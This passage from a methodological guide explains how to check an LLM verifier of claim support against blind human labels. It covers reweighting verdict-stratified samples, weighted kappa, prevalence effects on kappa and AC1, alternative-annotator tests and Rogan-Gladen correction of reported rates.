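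*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives useful rules for deciding whether an answer adds something to its source. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning adds nothing. Advice counts as an addition only if it states a fact. Strengthening the source, for example by changing "may" to "will" or "most" to "all", always counts as an addition.

The annotators and the verifier should receive the same rules and evidence. Otherwise the study partly measures the difference between two sets of instructions. The guidelines should also tell annotators what to do when they could defend two labels, for instance by letting them mark both.

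A short trial round shows where the annotation rules are unclear. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of models that judge research reports, the annotators practised on a separate sample before the main work. Pairs from the trial should stay out of the final sample, because the team has already adjusted the rules to fit them.

### Draw the sample by verdict, then reweight

A random sample is the simplest choice, but it may contain hardly any examples of a rare verdict. In the clinical study, Zhang and colleagues had their verifier, deepseek-v4-flash, judge 7,049 claims made by fourteen models. It marked 3,902 as fully supported, 3,027 as partially supported and 120 as neither. A random sample of 70 claims would have included about one of those 120.

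They therefore sampled by verdict, taking 30 "fully supported", 30 "partially supported" and 10 "neither". Two annotators labelled all 70 without seeing the verdicts:

| Verdict | Share of all verdicts | Confirmed by annotator 1 | Confirmed by annotator 2 | 95% interval, annotator 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 55.4% | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 89–100% |
| Partially supported | 42.9% | 26 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 70–95% |
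| Neither | 1.7% | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 49–94% |

Such a sample directly shows how often people confirm each verdict. It doesn't directly show overall agreement, because "neither" makes up 14% of the sample but under 2% of the verdicts in use. To estimate overall agreement, one multiplies each confirmation rate by the verdict's real share and adds the results. For the first annotator:

0.554 × 30/30 + 0.429 × 26/30 + 0.017 × 8/10 = 0.94

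The unweighted figure was 91.4%. For the second annotator, reweighting raises agreement from 88.6% to 92%. The change is small because both annotators confirmed most verdicts of every kind. Combining the three intervals with the same weights gives a range of roughly 85% to 97% for the first annotator. Much of that uncertainty comes from the "fully supported" verdicts, although the annotators found no errors among them. Finding thirty out of thirty correct is still compatible with an error rate of about one in ten, and this verdict covers more than half of the data.

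Reweighting matters more when confirmation rates differ widely. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) describes two verifiers that graded 3,000 responses, mostly from compressed financial models, and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252, plus another 252 on which the verifiers agreed, without seeing the verdicts or which model had written each response. The researcher agreed with one of the verifiers, DeepSeek, in about three fifths of the disputed cases. After reweighting, DeepSeek's agreement with the researcher was 91.4%, with a kappa of 0.83. Without reweighting, the published figures imply agreement of only about 77%, because disputed cases made up half of the labelled sample but 8.4% of all responses.

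This design uses annotators' time well because the cases where two verifiers disagree show the most about how they differ. It also includes cases where they agree, so annotators can find errors that both verifiers make.

Recall needs reweighting too. For example, the balanced sample in *GANDR* made the legal tool look better at catching doubtful assertions than it would probably be in ordinary use.

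### Have two people label without seeing the verdict

Annotators should not see the verifier's label, because people at TREC who saw it agreed with it far more often. Hiding which system wrote the claim also helps.

One annotator is not enough, because even careful people make mistakes. Mohammadi labelled 30 items alone in one round and disagreed with the verifier on 12. On rereading, Mohammadi attributed five to labelling errors, three to the verifier missing an unsupported addition, and four to borderline cases. Without the rereading, all 12 would have counted against the verifier.

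Researchers should calculate agreement between annotators before the annotators discuss anything. In the clinical study, the two annotators gave the same label to 64 of the 70 pairs (kappa 0.853). The verifier's kappa was 0.858 with one annotator and 0.810 with the other, so on this sample it agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. But both annotators co-wrote the study, and outside readers might have agreed less.

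The annotators then settle their disagreements by discussion or by asking a third person. They should still not know the verifier's label, and should record why they disagreed. A slip needs only a corrected label, a gap in the guidelines needs a new rule, and an ambiguous item should stay marked as ambiguous. Reviewing some of the pairs everyone agreed on is also worthwhile, because re-judging only the disagreements was a problem at TREC.

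Planted errors can supplement human labels. *Time to REFLECT* used a language model to insert one error into an otherwise unchanged research report or record of an agent's work. Two people checked that the error was present in the edited version and absent from the original, with a kappa of 0.86. Because researchers know which error was inserted, they can measure what a verifier misses without debating the label.

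The best of 14 models scored the original report higher than the damaged one in only 47.5% of cases. Ties counted as failures, so a result below 50% doesn't mean the model did worse than guessing. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so they can't replace a sample of real claims.

### Report the whole table

High overall agreement can hide poor performance on individual categories. In *Architecture Matters* (2026), a verifier sorted 384 answers into seven categories and matched the human labels 86.5% of the time. However, it found only two of the 13 answers that people had labelled "uncertain correct", a recall of 15% (95% interval about 4% to 42%). It also used the label "correct with detection" about 33 times, whereas people used it 16 times.

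A validation report should include the full confusion matrix, how often people and the verifier used each label, and the precision and recall for each label with intervals. If claims were sampled by the verifier's verdict, the label rates need reweighting. In the clinical study, the verifier marked 55% of claims as fully supported, while the reweighted rates for the two annotators were 61% and 63%, so the verifier was somewhat too strict.

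Claims from the same answer often share the same problem, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated claims. A bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the sample to see how much a result varies, can allow for this by redrawing whole answers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses this approach, redrawing each original item together with all its edited versions.

A final check is whether the verifier's errors affect the study's main result. When Rao and Callison-Burch replaced the model's labels with human ones on their 521 bibliographic fields, overall accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. The model's errors had little effect because a program had settled 94% of all fields without it.

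### Weighted kappa and the middle label

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. Weighted kappa gives a larger penalty to labels that are further apart:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by chance)

With three ordered labels, a disagreement between neighbouring labels has a penalty of 1 under both linear and quadratic weights, while a disagreement between opposite ends has a penalty of 2 under linear weights and 4 under quadratic weights. The first clinical annotator disagreed with the verifier on six pairs, always by one step, so the observed penalty is 6 under either scheme. With quadratic weights, the penalty expected by chance is 67.1, calculated from how often the annotator and the verifier each used each label. Quadratic weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 6/67.1 = 0.91.

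The second annotator disagreed by one step on seven pairs and by two steps on one, which gives an observed quadratic penalty of 11. The table compares these results with the TREC labels that assessors assigned from scratch. The TREC values and all the linear values are calculated from the matrices.

| | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical study, annotator 1 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
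| Clinical study, annotator 2 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| TREC, GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

Weighted kappa is reasonable if the labels form a scale and a one-step error does less harm than a two-step error. But it penalises a verifier only lightly for overusing the middle label, because "partial" is never more than one step from the right answer. GPT-4o's most common error at TREC, choosing "partial support" where assessors chose "no support", gets the smallest penalty. Weighted kappa should therefore appear beside the unweighted value and the confusion matrix. It does not suit labels such as "conflicting", which have no fixed place on the scale.

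### Kappa depends on how common each label is

Kappa depends on the mix of supported and unsupported claims in the sample, as well as on the verifier's accuracy. If a verifier accepts 90% of supported claims and rejects 90% of unsupported ones, it is right 90% of the time whatever the mix, but its kappa is 0.80 when half of the claims are supported and 0.43 when 95% are. The clinical study's kappas of 0.81 to 0.86 come from a sample with a chosen mix of verdicts, so they aren't directly comparable with kappas from other studies.

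In real data, one label can be far more common than the others. In *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*, Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026) had a model check whether reports about news articles contained the facts that assessors considered important. The assessors chose "none", meaning that the report did not cover the fact, for 86.4% of the checks. The model agreed with them 86.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.50.

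The reported Gwet's AC1 was 0.85. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa and is less affected by uneven label frequencies. However, a program that always answered "none" would have an AC1 of about 0.86 on these label frequencies, and a kappa of 0. A high AC1 therefore doesn't show that a verifier can recognise the rare labels. Precision and recall for those labels are more informative than either coefficient.

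### Agreement on rankings is a different result

In the same study, the model and the assessors ranked 26 systems in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.872. As with GPT-4o at TREC, agreement on rankings doesn't mean that the model's individual verdicts are reliable.

Suppose a verifier accepts 70% of supported claims and 40% of unsupported ones. For three systems whose true support rates are 50%, 60% and 70%, it will report rates of about 55%, 58% and 61%. It ranks the systems correctly, but it is wrong on about a third of the second system's claims, with a kappa of 0.30. It also reports gaps of about 3 points between systems when the true gaps are 10 points.

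Similar totals don't show that two verifiers agree on individual claims. In the clinical study, Zhang and colleagues had a second verifier, gpt-5-mini, judge 527 claims by gpt-5.4. It marked 76.3% as fully supported, and deepseek-v4-flash marked 76.9%, but the two verifiers' kappa of 0.62 implies that they labeled about 72 claims differently.

Anyone who wants to flag particular citations for a reader therefore has to measure agreement on items.

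### Can the verifier replace an annotator?

None of these measures includes a pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one that depends on how well people agree with each other. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label as the verifier, and the share who chose the same label as the annotator left out.
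3. Count how often the verifier does at least as well as that annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the verifier. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the verifier's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The verifier passes if it wins against at least half of them.

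Suppose one of three annotators labels an item "full", while the other two and the verifier label it "partial". If we omit the first annotator, the verifier matches both remaining annotators and the omitted annotator matches neither, so the verifier wins. If we omit either of the others instead, the verifier and the omitted annotator each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

The size of the allowance, ε, can decide the result. Suppose the verifier does at least as well as one annotator on 85 of 100 items, and the annotator does at least as well as the verifier on 88. With ε = 0.2, the verifier clearly wins (p is about 0.001). With ε = 0.1, the same data are not enough to show that it wins (p is about 0.09). Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts are more expensive. This gives a verifier the most leeway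 where the annotators are most skilled, which is hard to justify if errors have serious consequences.

In the experiments, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets with some kind of prompt, but results differed between tasks. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and consistency with the source. Of these four criteria, consistency is the closest to judging whether evidence supports a claim.

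The test is easier to pass when annotators are weak and usually harder when they disagree strongly. Uneven labels are also a problem, because if annotators mark nearly every claim as supported, a program that always answers "supported" will match them about as well as they match each other. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for such data.

The original test also requires the same annotators to label all the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement before and after using Krippendorff's alpha. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may rise by no more than 10%. This limit must hold in at least 95% of the draws. For example, if the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56.

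About 100 items were often enough. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. The clinical study couldn't have used either test because it had only two annotators.

Passing shows that the verifier can stand in for a typical annotator in the group, but the overall share of claims it marks as supported may still be wrong.

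### Correct the reported rate

Even a fairly accurate verifier can report a misleading rate. *Sensitivity* is another name for recall on supported claims, and *specificity* is the share of unsupported claims that the verifier rejects. The reported rate combines correctly accepted claims with wrongly accepted ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for language models:

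true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a verifier reports that 60% of claims are supported, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95:

(0.60 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.55 / 0.65 = 0.85

The estimate is 85%, far above the reported 60%, because this verifier rejects nearly a third of the supported claims.

The correction adds uncertainty because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. If the 60% comes from 1,000 claims, and sensitivity and specificity come from 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, the interval formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a range of 73% to 99%. An interval that ignored the verifier's errors would run from 57% to 63% and would not include the corrected estimate.

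Human labels alone are sometimes a better choice than a corrected verifier. If people labelled a random 200 of the 1,000 claims and found 85% supported, the interval would be about 80% to 90%. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected verifier gives a better estimate than the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, and even then the verifier is better only when the true rate falls in a range around 50%. None of the seven models they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, met the condition. The verifier is still useful if the team needs a verdict on every claim or wants to reuse the error rates for later batches.

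When researchers sample by verdict, they choose how many of each verdict to include, so the raw table would give the wrong sensitivity and they must reweight it first. If the sample comes from the same data as the reported rate, an easier method is to multiply each verdict's share of that data by the proportion of those verdicts that people call supported, then add the products. This method gives the clinical rates of 61% and 63%.

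The easier method can fail on a new batch with a different mix of claims. Suppose the verifier in the example was checked on data in which half of the claims were supported. In that data, 93% of the claims it labelled "supported" and 24% of those it labelled "not supported" were actually supported. Applying these proportions to the new batch gives 0.60 × 0.93 + 0.40 × 0.24 = 0.66, well below the correct 85%. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

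### Three labels

With three labels, sensitivity and specificity become a table that gives, for each human label, how often the verifier chooses each of its own. For GPT-4o at TREC, the reconstructed matrix gives:

| Human label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.745 | 0.218 | 0.037 |
| Partial | 0.400 | 0.486 | 0.114 |
| None | 0.170 | 0.435 | 0.394 |

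If *f*, *p* and *n* are the true shares of full, partial and no support, GPT-4o's share of "full" verdicts should be 0.745*f* + 0.400*p* + 0.170*n*. The other two columns give similar equations. Solving all three is the same as inverting the matrix, and the formula for two labels is a special case.

Here are the results for two invented batches in which GPT-4o's verdicts differ only slightly:

| | Full | Partial | None |
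|---|---|---|---|
| First batch, GPT-4o's verdicts | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| First batch, corrected | 42% | 30% | 28% |
| Second batch, GPT-4o's verdicts | 48% | 39% | 13% |
| Second batch, corrected | 33% | 52% | 15% |

Moving three claims in a hundred from "none" to "partial" raises the corrected estimate of partial support from 30% to 52%. In a sample of a few hundred claims, chance could easily cause a shift of that size. The correction is unstable because GPT-4o used "partial support" almost as often for unsupported pairs (43.5%) as for partially supported ones (48.6%), so its verdicts do little to distinguish the two. A team with such a verifier should report a corrected rate only for full support, or estimate the share of partial support from human labels.

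### When the correction fails

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so it becomes unstable as that value approaches 0. At 0, the verifier accepts supported and unsupported claims at the same rate, and no correction is possible.

Small human samples cause a similar problem. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that estimated error rates can drift to implausible values when labels are scarce. Their method estimates the true rate and the verifier's error rates together, and keeps the error rates within ranges based on the human labels. This adds a small bias but reduces random variation. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all items alike. A version with separate error rates for different levels of the verifier's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared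 with the strongest alternative.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the verifier's error rates stay the same on new material. The entailment model that Goo and colleagues tested is an extreme case. Correcting its results on AI-written scientific answers with its error rates from SciFact gives a "true" rate of 359%. That figure is clearly impossible, but a smaller mismatch in error rates could produce a wrong figure that looks plausible.

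Error rates can also differ between the models being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of human labels to correct several models' scores without first checking that the verifier's error rates are similar for each model. Suppose two models each have 80% of their claims supported. The verifier's specificity is 0.90 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.90 for the first model, whose claims are plainly worded, and 0.80 for the second. It marks 74% of the first model's claims as supported and 66% of the second's. Correcting both scores with the average sensitivity of 0.85 gives 85% and 75%, which widens the gap even though the true rates are equal.

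No correction can repair the human labels. If the annotators were too strict, the corrected rate will be too low.

### Repeat the check after every change

Mohammadi's pilot, published in November 2026, shows how quickly a validation result can become outdated. Language models answered questions with three parts, using reference material that covered only some of them. A verifier, claude-haiku-4-5, then judged each part. Mohammadi compared its verdicts with blind hand labels in three rounds of 30 parts each:

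| Round | Change | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original labels | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| 2 | New verdict added | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Boundary rules added | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
| 3, claude-sonnet-5-5 as verifier | Boundary rules added | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

The new verdict, a kind of partial support, was for answers that were correct according to the material but added an unsupported claim. Mohammadi introduced it because both disagreements in the first round concerned such answers. The verifier and the labeller could easily determine whether a part had been answered, but it was much harder for them to agree on whether the answer went slightly beyond the source.

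One person provided all the labels, and the third round used different answers from the first two. The fall from 28 to 18 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the later differences are too small to show that either the new rules or the second verifier helped.

Changing the verifier also changed the study's conclusion. When claude-haiku-4-5 graded both its own answers and those of the other model tested, it handled 10 percentage points more parts correctly than the other model (interval 1 to 19). With claude-sonnet-5-5 as the verifier, the difference was −2 points (interval −11 to 8). The second verifier found more unsupported additions in both models' answers, so claude-haiku-4-5's general leniency probably explains more of the change than a preference for its own answers does.

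If only the verifier's prompt or model changes, the team can test the new version on claims that people have already labelled. If the label definitions change, people have to relabel at least the claims near the boundaries that moved. In both cases, the team should keep some labelled claims unused until the end, because repeatedly adjusting a prompt on the same 100 claims will eventually fit it to the peculiarities of those claims.
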